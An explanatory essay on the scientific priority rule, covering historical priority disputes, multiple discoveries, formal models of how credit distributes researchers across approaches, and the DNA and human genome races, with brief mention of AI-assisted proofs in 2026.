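# The priority rule in science and risk-taking in research races

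## What the priority rule is and which risks it may affect

The priority rule is the convention by which scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it public first. Anyone who reaches the same result later gets little or nothing. The credit is mainly recognition. Colleagues cite the first paper, sometimes name the finding after its author, and remember that author when they fill posts and award prizes. No law requires the rule, but researchers follow it more or less everywhere. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2003) describes it as rewarding the first at the expense of everyone else working towards the same goal, however close they had come. Scientists who lose a result this way say that a rival has "scooped" them.

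In its strictest form the rule is winner-take-all, so the first team gets everything and the others get nothing. François Arago, secretary of the French Academy of Sciences in the first half of the nineteenth century, took this view and held that a lead of days, hours or even minutes could decide priority. The rule is looser in practice, and the biologists Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, point to many discoveries for which several groups share the credit although they published at different times. Economists have since measured the winner's advantage in one field, protein research, and defended the rule as a way of rewarding scientists for publishing what they know.

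Teams are in a priority race when they work towards the same result at the same time, each hoping to be first. This might make researchers faster, bolder or more careless. These are separate effects, and different people bear the consequences of each.

### Three disputes

Isaac Newton developed calculus in the mid-1660s and showed it to only a few correspondents. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed his own version in the 1670s and published it in 1684, twenty years before Newton printed a full account. Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarism, and Leibniz appealed to the Royal Society, whose president was Newton. A committee of the Society ruled in Newton's favor in 1712. Newton had chosen its members and drafted much of its report. Historians now hold that the two men worked independently. Leibniz had the better claim under a rule that credits the first to publish, but the committee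 credited the first to invent, and Newton maintained that second inventors have no rights.

The quarrel over water went differently. In the early 1780s Henry Cavendish, James Watt and Antoine Lavoisier each had some claim to have shown that water is a compound, not an element. Cavendish was painfully shy and Watt was not very assertive, so their friends did much of the arguing. The naturalist Jean-André De Luc told Watt that Cavendish had taken Watt's theory without naming him. In the 1830s, when both men were long dead, Arago reopened the case on Watt's behalf and English scientists defended Cavendish.

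Charles Darwin had worked on natural selection for about twenty years without publishing it when, in June 1858, he received an essay from Alfred Russel Wallace containing the same idea. Darwin wrote that he would rather burn his whole book than have Wallace think he had behaved shabbily. His friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker presented papers by both men to the Linnean Society of London on 1 July, and Darwin and Wallace stayed on good terms for life.

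### Merton's explanation

In "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton drew on these disputes and many others to ask why scientists fight over priority at all. He reached his answer by ruling out other explanations.

Merton argued that simultaneous discovery gives scientists an occasion to dispute priority but does not cause the dispute. Scientists know that others may reach the same result independently. They could acknowledge this and not argue over it, which is nearly what Darwin and Wallace did, so something else must turn the coincidence into a dispute.

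Vanity may also explain priority disputes, perhaps because all people are egotists or because science attracts more than its share of them. This fits Newton but not Cavendish or Watt, and modest people often take part in these disputes. A stronger objection is that the loudest people are often bystanders. De Luc had made no claim to the composition of water, and Arago stood to gain no credit for it whatever the verdict, yet such people write as though somebody had committed an outrage.

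Merton took that tone as a clue, because people with nothing at stake who are morally indignant most likely believe that somebody has broken a norm. He traced the norm to the scientist's job, which is to add to knowledge. Originality shows that a scientist has done this job, and only other scientists can certify it. In Vale and Hyman's retelling, a finding belongs to the scientist alone until it is disclosed, but until then it does nothing for the scientist's reputation or for science. After disclosure everyone may use it, and the only property the discoverer has left is recognition for having made the discovery. On this account, denying that recognition is a kind of theft, and onlookers respond as they would to other thefts.

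Merton argued that so many scientists are ashamed of caring about priority because science teaches both humility and originality, and the two demands conflict. Darwin, for example, told Hooker that he thought it miserable of himself to care about priority at all.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the bystanders were disinterested. Friends have loyalties, and Watt's son had pressed his father's case on Arago. Patriotism is also a common motive, though it does not explain why Arago, a Frenchman who could have championed Lavoisier, supported Watt. Even so, a norm does seem to be at work, since partisans who want to win over the public need a grievance that the public will recognise.

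Merton's findings concern quarrels after a discovery, and it is a further claim that the norm changes what scientists do beforehand, when they choose a problem or decide when to publish. Darwin's conduct gives some evidence that it can. After Wallace's essay arrived, he put aside the enormous treatise he had been writing and finished a shorter book, *On the Origin of Species*, in little more than a year. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, written after James Watson's memoir of the DNA race had startled the public, Merton (1970) disputed the belief that racing for priority was new.

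### Multiples

Scientists have more to fear from delay the more often others are about to find the same thing. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the word "multiples" for independent discoveries of the same thing, whether they come at almost the same moment or years apart. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 of them. The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes practically inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem, because of some social need or developments inside the science. Who makes the discovery is then something of an accident. Merton noted that this explanation is itself a multiple. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein were among those who came upon it, and Francis Bacon had set down some of its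 main ingredients 350 years before Merton's paper.

Merton went further in a 1961 essay. Its central claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that those made by only one person need special explanation. Any list of known multiples is certainly incomplete, because a scientist who reads of a rival's success usually drops the work and leaves no record of how close it was to completion. But the claim that all discoveries are multiples "in principle" is very hard to test, because nobody can rerun history without the first discoverer.

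A recent example came on 23 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, settling a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI, a rival company, released its own proof a few hours later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, judged from a first look that the techniques were similar. Both proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n×n table of numbers grows faster than any polynomial in n. Anthropic's lower bound, exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), is slightly stronger than OpenAI's, exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))).

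In July 2026 two papers on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states to stop anyone from splitting a coded message into two readable copies, were submitted even closer together, three hours apart. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, submitted one, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, two professors in California, submitted the other. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at a talk in Berkeley earlier that month, and that both teams credited the same OpenAI model with the core ideas. The case is a small example of Merton's two conditions, a shared tool and a shared object of attention. It is less clear whether the result is a true multiple. The teams worked separately and used the model in different ways, but if the main idea came from one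 system both times, the proofs were arguably not independent.

Multiples also affect how much society gains from speed. If a second team would have published three hours later, the first team's haste made the knowledge available only three hours sooner, but under a strict winner-take-all rule it would determine who got all the credit.

### Who decides that someone was first

Science has no official body that decides who has priority, apart from prize committees in a few cases. Scientists settle it by crediting one another in papers and at meetings. Vale and Hyman contrast this with the patent system, where an authority grants or refuses patents under written guidelines and a court can hear challenges. They divide the process of establishing priority in science into two steps. Disclosure is the release of the work, with its data and methods, in a lasting public place that records the date.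 Validation is the community's judgement of whether the work is right and whether it matters. This judgement can take years, and often takes longest for the most novel work.

Gross (1998), in *Do Disputes over Priority Tell Us Anything about Science?*, argues that a research race has no objective finishing line, because discovery is a judgement that scientists make in retrospect, by reading the articles in a certain way. His example is the conflict between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over TRF, a brain hormone that acts on the thyroid through the pituitary gland. In 1966 Schally's group reported isolating TRF from pigs. In 1969 Guillemin's group published the molecular structure of TRF from sheep, and Schally's group reported that the hormone was identical to a synthetic compound of the same structure. Any of the three could be called the discovery, and the publication dates don't determine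 which one was. *The Nobel Duel* (Asimov Press) recounts that Guillemin and Schally each received a quarter of a Nobel Prize. Crease, in *Priority battles*, describes the same problem with dark energy, where scientists agreed that they had discovered something but disagreed about when.

Gross's point is strongest for discoveries made piece by piece. It applies less to the proof of a conjecture stated exactly in 1979, because everyone knows in advance what would count as success. It still matters for haste, because if colleagues decide afterwards what the discovery was, they can weigh the quality of the evidence along with the date, and a rushed paper may not secure the credit. Vale and Hyman give natural selection as an example. Darwin and Wallace both get credit for the idea, but the mass of evidence in the *Origin* tied Darwin's name to evolution, as Wallace himself acknowledged.

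Zoologists permanently append to a species' name the name of the person who first described it, so a bad description that comes first earns its author the same lasting mention as a good one. In 1849, while studying barnacles, Darwin called this practice "the greatest curse to Natural History". He complained that it flattered people who dashed off descriptions in two or three lines and discouraged those willing to take time and care.

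### Three kinds of risk

Darwin's complaint is about reliability risk, the chance that a published result is wrong or poor because somebody rushed it. Most of the harm falls on readers who rely on the result. They may also wait a long time for a correction, because the priority rule rewards coming first and anyone who checks another person's finding comes second. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* that the rule therefore systematically discourages replication, and that favourable accounts of it, including Strevens's, assume without saying so that published findings would hold up if someone repeated the work.

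Project risk is the chance that a line of research yields nothing. For example, Ragavan had tried the unclonable encryption problem a couple of years before and made no progress. The attempt produced nothing that could mislead readers, but Ragavan lost time, and a larger project would also have wasted a funder's money.

Hazard to others is harm that research may do to people who take no part in it. Late in November 2026 rumours spread that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would have broken the encryption that protects much of the world's online traffic. In fact the company had found an attack on a little-used scheme, and the attack needs a quantum computer with more quantum bits than the known universe has atoms. If the rumour had been true, the research would have succeeded and its result would have been correct, so neither of the other risks would have occurred,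 but the danger to strangers would have been severe.

The priority rule can raise some of these risks while lowering others. Suppose that two teams attack a problem by independent routes, each with an even chance of solving it, and that if both succeed, either is equally likely to be first. The chance that at least one team solves it is 1 − (1/2 × 1/2), or three in four, compared with one in two for a team working alone. Yet under winner-take-all, each team's chance of getting the credit is only three in eight, down from one in two. The race therefore makes the problem less likely to stay unsolved and any given team more likely to get no credit. A team facing those odds may rush to publish, which raises reliability risk. However, if the losing team also publishes, readers can compare two solutions, which gives some protection against error.

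A race can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another, and judging it fairly requires all three. Harm to outsiders needs the closest attention because the credit system does the least to discourage it. A team whose project fails earns no credit, and a team that publishes bad work may lose its reputation when colleagues find out. But harming outsiders doesn't change when a discovery was made or whether it is correct, so a team can do such harm and still come first.

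## How the race for the structure of DNA spread researchers over rival approaches

By 1951 many biologists suspected that genes consist of DNA, but nobody knew how the molecule's atoms fit together. Three groups tried to find out over the next two years. At King's College London, Maurice Wilkins, Rosalind Franklin and a student, Raymond Gosling, fired X-rays at DNA fibres and tried to work out the structure from the patterns the scattered rays left on film. At the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, Francis Crick and James Watson built scale models and looked for an arrangement that agreed with known chemistry and other people's X-ray data. Linus Pauling, at the California Institute of Technology, also worked with models. He had used them to find the alpha helix, a coil that occurs in many proteins, before the Cavendish did.

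### The race and Pauling's mistake

Watson and Crick's first model, in November 1951, had three chains with the phosphate groups on the inside. Franklin came from London to see it and pointed out that it left room for far too little water. Lawrence Bragg, the head of the laboratory, then told the pair to leave DNA to King's. A year later Pauling took up the problem in earnest, and after about five weeks, on 31 December 1952, he and his colleague Robert Corey submitted a structure for publication. It also had three chains with the phosphates inside. Pauling and Corey had left hydrogen atoms on the phosphate groups, but DNA is an acid and gives those hydrogens up in water. The groups then carry negative charges that would push the three chains apart.

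A copy of Pauling's paper reached Cambridge in late January 1953 through his son Peter, a student there. Watson and Crick spotted the mistake and expected Pauling to spot it soon. Bragg let them return to their models. Wilkins showed Watson one of the best King's photographs without telling Franklin, and Max Perutz, a Cambridge colleague, gave Watson and Crick a report with her measurements. They had the double helix by early March. *Nature* published it on 25 April, together with two papers from King's.

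Pauling's paper is an example of reliability risk, and it was clearly hasty. He relied on old photographs that blurred two forms of DNA together, and he published before comparing his structure with the X-ray evidence in detail. It is less clear that rivalry caused the haste. Pauling knew that King's had better photographs, because he had asked Wilkins for them in 1951 and Wilkins had refused. But in a well-known story, his wife asked him afterwards why he had not worked harder on the problem if it was so important. Overconfidence after his success with the alpha helix would explain the error about as well as fear of losing the race.

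Watson and Crick also hurried, taking about five weeks, and their paper, like Pauling's, called the structure unproved. But they had better data. Their own three-chain model of 1951 was about as bad as Pauling's, but Franklin saw it before they could publish it. Pauling's error probably did readers little harm, since the correct structure appeared two months later.

### Kitcher's problem

The race also bears on project risk. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) told a fable about chemists who want to find the structure of a "very important molecule". Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, call DNA his motivating case. The chemists can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure,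 because only model building would have worked.

Each chemist in the fable makes a sensible choice, but the community does badly because they all choose the same approach. Kitcher thought the same problem arises with theories. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists had what looked like good physical reasons to reject continental drift, but luckily for geology, a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on it.

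In a neighbouring country, Kitcher continued, the chemists are ruthless egoists who care only about winning a prize. If an approach succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of the prize, so each chemist's chance falls as more people join. A crowded approach can therefore be a bad choice even if it is likely to succeed. Some of the egoists move to model building for this reason, and their community finds the structure.

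Kitcher made this precise with success functions (he called them return functions). A success function gives the probability that an approach succeeds, given how many researchers work on it. In the simplest version an approach with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the best chance the approach could ever have, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose that *N* researchers choose between two approaches with ceilings *p*₁ and *p*₂, and that at most one of the approaches can work. The number who should take the first approach is

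*n* = *N*/2 + (ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*.

This is half the community plus a correction for the difference in promise. Prize-seekers instead settle at about *n* = *N* × *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂), if extra people help quickly and the weaker approach is not hopeless. In an invented example, 30 chemists choose between approaches with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, with *k* = 0.5. The best split is about 16 to 14 and the prize-seekers' split is 20 to 10, but both give a chance of success of almost 0.90. If all 30 joined the better approach, the chance would be 0.60.

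The result is less encouraging when an approach needs a critical mass of people to have much chance of success. A single chemist then gains nothing by leaving the popular approach, and a large community of egoists can get stuck on that approach just as the high-minded community does. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors could help, because a director who changes approach takes a whole group along. Directors can also take people off an approach, as Bragg did with his ban in 1951.

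The real race fits the fable only in part. The approaches at King's and Cambridge were not independent. The journalist Nicholas Wade calls Franklin's X-ray data essential to Watson and Crick's discovery. If everyone had built models, nobody would have had the measurements to test them against. The probability that model building would succeed therefore depended on how many people were doing X-ray work, which Kitcher's formula leaves out. The wish for credit was also not Watson and Crick's only reason for building models. British scientists broadly accepted that DNA fibres were the King's group's to study, so the pair could not easily have done the X-ray work themselves.

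### Four researchers and one prize

An invented example shows both how a prize helps the community and where it goes wrong. Four researchers choose between approaches A and B. A succeeds with probability 0.60 if one person works on it, 0.70 with two, 0.74 with three and 0.76 with four. The corresponding probabilities for B are 0.40, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.56. The approaches succeed or fail independently. The researchers on the winning approach share one prize equally, and if both approaches succeed, a coin toss decides which was first.

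| People on A and B | Chance that somebody solves it | Expected share of the prize, each member of A | Expected share of the prize, each member of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.76 | 0.190 | – |
| 3 and 1 | 0.844 | 0.197 | 0.252 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.85 | 0.263 | 0.163 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.816 | 0.438 | 0.126 |

If all four researchers choose A because it has the better odds, the chance of a solution is 0.76. Researchers who want credit would not all stay on A, because one who moved to B alone would raise their expected share of the credit from 0.190 to 0.252. With three on A and one on B, nobody gains by moving. A second researcher who left A for B would drop from 0.197 to 0.163, and the one on B would drop from 0.252 to 0.190 by returning to A. The chance of failure is therefore 0.156 when researchers seek credit, compared with 0.24 when they all choose A.

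The best split is two and two, but researchers seeking credit would not keep to it. Either member of B could raise their expected share of the credit from 0.163 to 0.197 by moving to A. The move raises A's chance of success by only 0.04, but the newcomer gets a third of whatever credit A wins, and most of that comes from the two people already there. The loss to the community is small in this example, at 0.006.

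### Why Strevens defends paying only the first

Kitcher's egoists want a prize, but he did not discuss the priority rule itself. Strevens discusses it in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, where he treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to distribute researchers over approaches and asks which system benefits society most. One alternative to the priority rule, which he calls Marge, rewards scientists for how much they increase their own project's probability of success. A rival's success doesn't change that reward, so in expectation Marge is equivalent to rewarding every success, whether it comes first or second.

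Strevens argues that in science a second success usually adds little. Franklin's notebooks show that she was close to the double helix by late February 1953, but if King's had reached it a few months after Cambridge, biologists would have learned almost nothing new. In other cases a second success adds more. Strevens (2013) notes in *Herding and the quest for credit* that two cures for one disease may help partly different patients, so that together they do more good than either alone, though less than the sum of their separate benefits. A second result is also worth more when the first may be wrong, as happened in this race, where the first published structure, Pauling's, was incorrect.

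If only one success matters, rewarding only the first might work better than rewarding every success. Let A succeed with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is *a* + *b* − *ab*. Someone who joins A and raises its chance by a small amount *s* raises the overall chance by only *s*(1 − *b*), because the improvement makes no difference when B succeeds. A scheme that rewards every success gives credit for the full *s*. The priority rule, with a coin toss for ties, gives credit for *s*(1 − *b*/2), because A still wins half the time when both succeed. This is halfway between *s* and the improvement's actual value, *s*(1 − *b*).

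With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5, the same small improvement is worth 0.5*s* to society if made to A and 0.3*s* if made to B. Rewarding every success would give both improvements the same reward. The priority rule would give 0.75*s* for A and 0.65*s* for B, a difference that is at least in the right direction. The rule therefore sends more people to the stronger approach than rewarding every success would, which is better for society in this setting.

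The example of the four researchers above seems to contradict this. If every successful approach earned its own prize, a member of A in the three-and-one split would expect 0.74/3, or 0.247, by staying and 0.50/2, or 0.25, by moving to B. The four would settle at two and two, the best split, and the priority rule's extra pull towards A would do harm. This result depends on how the members of an approach share their credit. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, quote Strevens's assumption that members divide it according to their contributions. If the third member of A earned credit only for adding 0.04, that person would do better on B, and the four would split two and two under both reward schemes. So the case for the priority rule depends partly on whether members of a winning group share credit by contribution, and equal shares are enough to undermine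 it.

Whether the priority rule makes scientists bolder depends on what it is compared with. More researchers take the weaker approach under the rule than if everyone followed the best odds, but fewer than if the community rewarded every success. These models also hold the problem fixed and vary only the approach to it, so they don't cover the choice between a safe project and a bold one.

### What scientists know about each other's work

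Kitcher and Strevens both assume that every scientist knows the success functions and how many people are on each approach. Muldoon and Weisberg doubted both assumptions and dropped them in computer simulations. They scattered 500 simulated scientists over a surface and let each see only the colleagues within a certain distance, which represented how well scientists communicate. One at a time, the scientists joined whichever of two projects offered them the larger reward under the Marge scheme. The projects had the same maximum chance of success and the same payoff, but one needed more people.

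In the simulations, scientists could all see one another once the radius reached about 24 units, and most then took the harder project, as in Strevens's model. At a radius of 12 or less, most took the easier one, and below 7 nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees few colleagues thinks that few people are working on either project, and in that situation one more person makes more difference on the easier one.

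This is probably too pessimistic, because the simulated scientists behave as though colleagues they can't see don't exist, while a real scientist would guess that there were others. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that the guess would be poor, since scientists mostly talk to people who work on similar things and have no good way of knowing how large their field is. That seems right, but even a poor guess would be much better than assuming there are no others.

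Uncertainty about the success functions caused fewer errors. When scientists differed in how easy they thought the projects were, 1% to 7% of them ended up on the wrong one, or up to about 12% when the projects truly differed more. Usually too many chose the easier project, but with only 50 scientists, about 17% wrongly moved to the harder one. Combining the two kinds of ignorance sometimes helped, because the mistakes partly cancelled out.

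Muldoon and Weisberg add that the priority rule would make the crowding worse and might leave nobody on the less promising approach. They infer this from the rule's known tendency to favour the stronger approach, since the simulations they describe use the Marge reward scheme instead. In a later paper, Strevens accepts that the rule can fail through "herding", in which one approach attracts far more researchers than is best. He also notes that funding agencies try to draw scientists into neglected areas, but have very little power compared with an imaginary official who could assign every scientist to an approach.

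Muldoon and Weisberg exempt DNA from their criticism because the field was small. Even so, some researchers knew more about their rivals' work than others did. Watson and Crick had Pauling's manuscript within a month of its submission, while Pauling had never seen the best photographs from King's College London.

### Who gets the credit

Strevens's model also assumes that whoever comes first will get the credit. Rubin and Schneider object that individual scientists credit whomever they hear about, and prestige follows once enough of them agree. In 1935, for example, Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the flaw independently in 1964, when physicists were more willing to listen, and he is the one they remember for it.

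In Rubin and Schneider's simulations, two scientists make the same discovery at the same time. The other members of a network of 100 then learn of it one by one, and each credits the discoverer whose news is closest through their contacts. If two thirds of the network credit the same discoverer, that scientist wins all the prestige. Older members tend to win because they have had longer to collect contacts. In a version where a once-excluded group entered the field gradually, members of the established group won 42.3% of the contests against equally skilled newcomers and lost 16.7%, with the rest tied.

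This affects which approach scientists choose if they expect it. In Rubin and Schneider's model, 100 scientists are divided between a strong programme, which succeeds with probability *n*/(*n* + 10) when *n* people work on it, and a weak one, which succeeds with probability *m*/(*m* + 50) when *m* people do. The best split is 70 on the strong programme and 30 on the weak one. The community starts at that split, and new scientists then choose according to each programme's chance of success and how often people like themselves have recently won credit there. The community quickly moved away from the best split, even when scientists had no preference for contacts from their own group.

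Some of that movement may have nothing to do with networks. Strevens claims only that the priority rule gets close to the best split, so a community that starts at the best split could be expected to drift a little. Rubin and Schneider also suggest that scientists with few contacts might deliberately choose a less promising programme, where fewer well-known rivals could take the credit. That programme would then have too many people on it, which is the opposite of Muldoon and Weisberg's worry.

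### Who enters the race

So far the number of researchers has been fixed. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, ask instead who joins a race in the first place. Each scientist in their model has an amount of "scientific capital" *h*, meaning ability together with money, equipment and contacts. Joining costs a fixed sum *F*, plus *x* per unit of capital for every unit of time spent away from ordinary work. The race is winner-take-all, with a prize worth *V*. If the problem has difficulty *d* and the racers have total capital *H*, the race lasts *d*/*H* on average and a scientist wins it with probability *h*/*H*. The expected payoff is therefore

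(*V* − *xd*) × *h*/*H* − *F*.

Bergstrom and colleagues give an example with three scientists, who have capital of 10, 5 and 4, and set *V* = 20, *d* = 5, *x* = 1 and *F* = 4. If the two strongest race, they can expect payoffs of 6 and 1. The weakest would expect to lose 0.84 by joining, so stays out. A race between the strongest and the weakest would also be stable, but Bergstrom and colleagues think it less likely because the middle scientist has more to lose by staying out. They conclude that only the scientists with the most capital will race for a big problem.

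Pauling fits that prediction well. Watson and Crick fit it badly, at least as individuals, since Watson was in his early twenties and Crick had not finished a doctorate, though they had the Cavendish's support. The model also assumes the same entry cost for everyone, whereas building models of DNA with borrowed data took few resources. In the example, the weakest scientist would join the other two if that scientist's entry cost alone fell from 4 to 3.

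Bergstrom and colleagues also question the usual belief that sharing partial results speeds up a race. In another of their examples, two microbiologists with capital of 10 and 6 have to solve a problem in two stages. If they publish each stage separately, both work on the first, but the weaker one then drops out because the second stage has an expected return of 5.6 and a fixed cost of 6. If only the complete solution earns credit, both stay to the end. On these numbers, the complete solution takes 2.44 units of time on average with sharing and 2.31 without. The difference is small and depends on the weaker scientist being very close to dropping out, so Bergstrom and colleagues have shown that sharing can slow a race but not that it usually does. In 1953, partial results kept the weaker team in the race. Watson and Crick could finish their model because they had the King's measurements, which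 were unpublished and which Franklin had not agreed to give them.

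## The human genome race and the economics of paying the first to publish

Franklin's measurements helped her rivals before she had any credit for them. Scientists with valuable results therefore have a reason to keep them secret, yet most publish, and many hurry to. In *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained this by treating the priority rule as a way to reward people whose work is hard to supervise. A few years later, the race between a publicly funded project and a private company to sequence the human genome tested their explanation.

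### Paying for results

Knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers want to know what an idea is before they pay for it, and once they know, they no longer need to pay. Many people can use the same idea at once without using it up, so charging for it excludes people who could have used it at no extra cost. Governments therefore pay for much research out of taxes and let everyone use the findings, but they then have to make sure scientists do the work.

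A university can check that a scientist comes to the laboratory and gives lectures, but not how hard the scientist thinks. It also learns little from a failure, because an unlucky scientist and a lazy one may both produce nothing. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, draw on the 1994 paper and note that if pay depended on effort, anyone could slack and claim to have worked hard. Pay has to depend on results instead, because other scientists can check them once they are published.

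Like Strevens, David (2003) argues in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* that only the first result is rewarded because a second success usually adds little. He contrasts research with mining, where a second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first. Barba Navaretti and colleagues add that a prize for second place would reward copying, since anyone can copy a published result and claim to have found it independently, and it is often hard to tell how far behind the losers were. Neither reason always holds, because a repeat can expose an error and dated records can show what each team had, as with the two encryption papers.

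The rule also brings findings into the open, because scientists get credit only for what they publish. Merton had already observed that recognition is all a discoverer still owns after disclosure. Economists added that exchanging disclosure for recognition benefits everyone else, who can check the finding and may have the skills or equipment to use it in ways the discoverer could not. The incentive works best for finished results, because a scientist who publishes a partial result may help a rival reach a more important one, and so may prefer to wait.

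Paying only winners would leave scientists to bear all the risk of their projects. Few people could afford a career in which they earned nothing most years, and banks would hesitate to lend to them, since a borrower who slacked would be less likely to win and repay the loan. Universities solve this by paying a fixed salary, often for teaching, and rewarding discoveries with promotions and prizes. The economist Kenneth Arrow called it "something of a lucky accident" that teaching and research go together so well.

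The salary works as insurance, and like other insurance it weakens an incentive, in this case the incentive to work hard. Suppose a scientist has a one in five chance of winning a race. A prize of $200,000 with no salary is worth $40,000 on average, but four times out of five the scientist gets nothing. A salary of $30,000 and a prize of $50,000 are worth the same on average, and a loser still gets $30,000. But slacking that halves the chance of winning costs the scientist $20,000 on average without the salary and only $5,000 with it. Without insurance, cautious scientists might avoid difficult problems, although a prize for the winner alone can also make risky projects too attractive.

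### Science and technology as reward systems

Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, had earlier contrasted two communities of researchers. Scientists add to a stock of knowledge that everyone can use, while technologists seek private profit from discoveries. Both may study the same subject by the same methods, but scientists publish their results for credit, and technologists keep theirs secret or patent them. The source of funding doesn't determine which community a researcher belongs to, so a military laboratory that hides its findings belongs to technology in this sense even though taxpayers fund it.

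Patents combine features of both systems. An inventor must disclose the invention, and being first matters, but the reward is a right to exclude others from using it. Publishing and patenting came into conflict at Bell Laboratories after its researchers made the first transistor in December 1947. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain had an interest in publishing to establish their priority, while the company wanted to understand the device better for its patent applications. It filed the first of these in February 1948 and kept the discovery secret for about seven months, until just before Bardeen and Brattain's paper appeared.

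Failure also has different consequences in science and technology. Carraro, Pomè and Siniscalco (2001), in *Science vs. Profit in Research*, note that success usually pays more in technology but failure can mean a loss, whereas a scientist who fails still has a salary. Dasgupta and David (1994) concluded that the norms of science serve the long-run growth of knowledge well, though not perfectly, but are quite unsuited to making the most money from that knowledge. They thought the scientific and technological communities benefit from each other, but warned that science depends on public money and may be more fragile than people suppose if that support declines.

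Rivalry can tempt scientists to break their own norms. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, report that Dasgupta and David expected competition to produce "deviant" behaviour and gave the example of structural biologists who deliberately delayed sharing experimental data. Scientists who do this can take credit for a finding while rivals still lack the data to build on it. Most journals in the field have required authors to deposit their data at publication since 1999. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Toward a new economics of science*, Dasgupta and David thought that strong norms and repeated dealings among scientists would limit many of the system's problems. These restraints are probably weaker when the prize comes only once, as it did with the human genome.

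### From a 2005 deadline to a draft in 2001

The human genome contains about three billion pairs of chemical letters, and sequencing it means finding their order. The Human Genome Project, an international effort with a budget of about $3 billion, began in 1990 and was due to finish by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequence on an open website within 24 hours under the "Bermuda rules", named after the place where their leaders had met.

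In May 1998 Craig Venter, a biologist who had once worked for the US National Institutes of Health, formed a company, Celera, to sequence the whole human genome within three years. Carraro and colleagues put its budget at about $300 million. Celera used the shotgun method, which breaks DNA at random into short pieces, reads them and uses computers to fit them back together. The public project also used this method, but it first divided the genome into large pieces with known positions. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once, which was faster but made the pieces harder to reassemble.

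The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003 and decided to release a draft first, as Williams (2010) recounts in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. It had previously aimed for a nearly perfect sequence, but now it wanted to put most of the genome in the public domain as soon as possible and correct the rest later.

On 26 June 2000 Bill Clinton and Tony Blair announced the two sequences together, with Venter and Francis Collins, the head of the American public effort. Carraro and colleagues describe the event as an attempt to make the two scientists look like equals, although most of the press thought Venter was well ahead. Neither side had a complete sequence. Both published drafts in February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. Celera then stopped sequencing, but the public project continued and declared its work complete in April 2003.

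The US National Human Genome Research Institute's figures show how much remained to do after the draft.

| Public sequence | Share of the gene-containing part | Errors | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | about 90% | about 1 in 1,000 letters | more than 150,000 |
| April 2003 | about 99% | fewer than 1 in 10,000 letters | fewer than 400 |

Even the 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not put in order. Another group of scientists published the missing parts in 2022.

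### What the race bought and what it cost

The public project finished two years before its original deadline and had a usable draft two years before that. Williams notes that many observers credit Celera's entry for the faster pace. They are probably right in part, since the public project announced its new plan within months of that entry. But John Sulston and Robert Waterston, two of the project's leaders, had proposed a faster and rougher sequence in late 1994, well before Celera existed. Better machines also arrived in the late 1990s, and Celera's parent company sold them to both sides. The race may therefore have saved less than two years.

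Celera's own sequence saved time for a fairly small number of genes. By Williams's count, 1,682 of 27,882 known genes, or 6%, appeared in Celera's 2001 draft before the public project had sequenced them. The public project sequenced 1,047 of these in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, so Celera was ahead by about 1.4 years on average. Any larger benefit from the race would have come from making the public project work faster.

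Drug companies reportedly paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for early access to its data, though they knew the same genes would be free by 2003. "They didn't want to wait for it," Venter said. The payments show that speed was valuable to the companies, but they don't measure its value to society. A company may pay for early data mainly to get ahead of a competitor, and patients gain little from that if the same drug would have arrived at nearly the same time anyway.

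The race also duplicated a lot of work. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The simple economics of research portfolios*, point out that parallel projects need not be wasteful, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. In 1998 some scientists doubted that computers could reassemble a whole human genome from short pieces, and Celera's attempt tested whether they could. Carraro and colleagues also welcomed the chance to compare two sequences. But the comparison was less useful because Celera had included the public project's data in its own assembly. Leaders of the public project argued in 2002 that Celera's sequence therefore did not independently show that its method worked. Celera's scientists disputed this.

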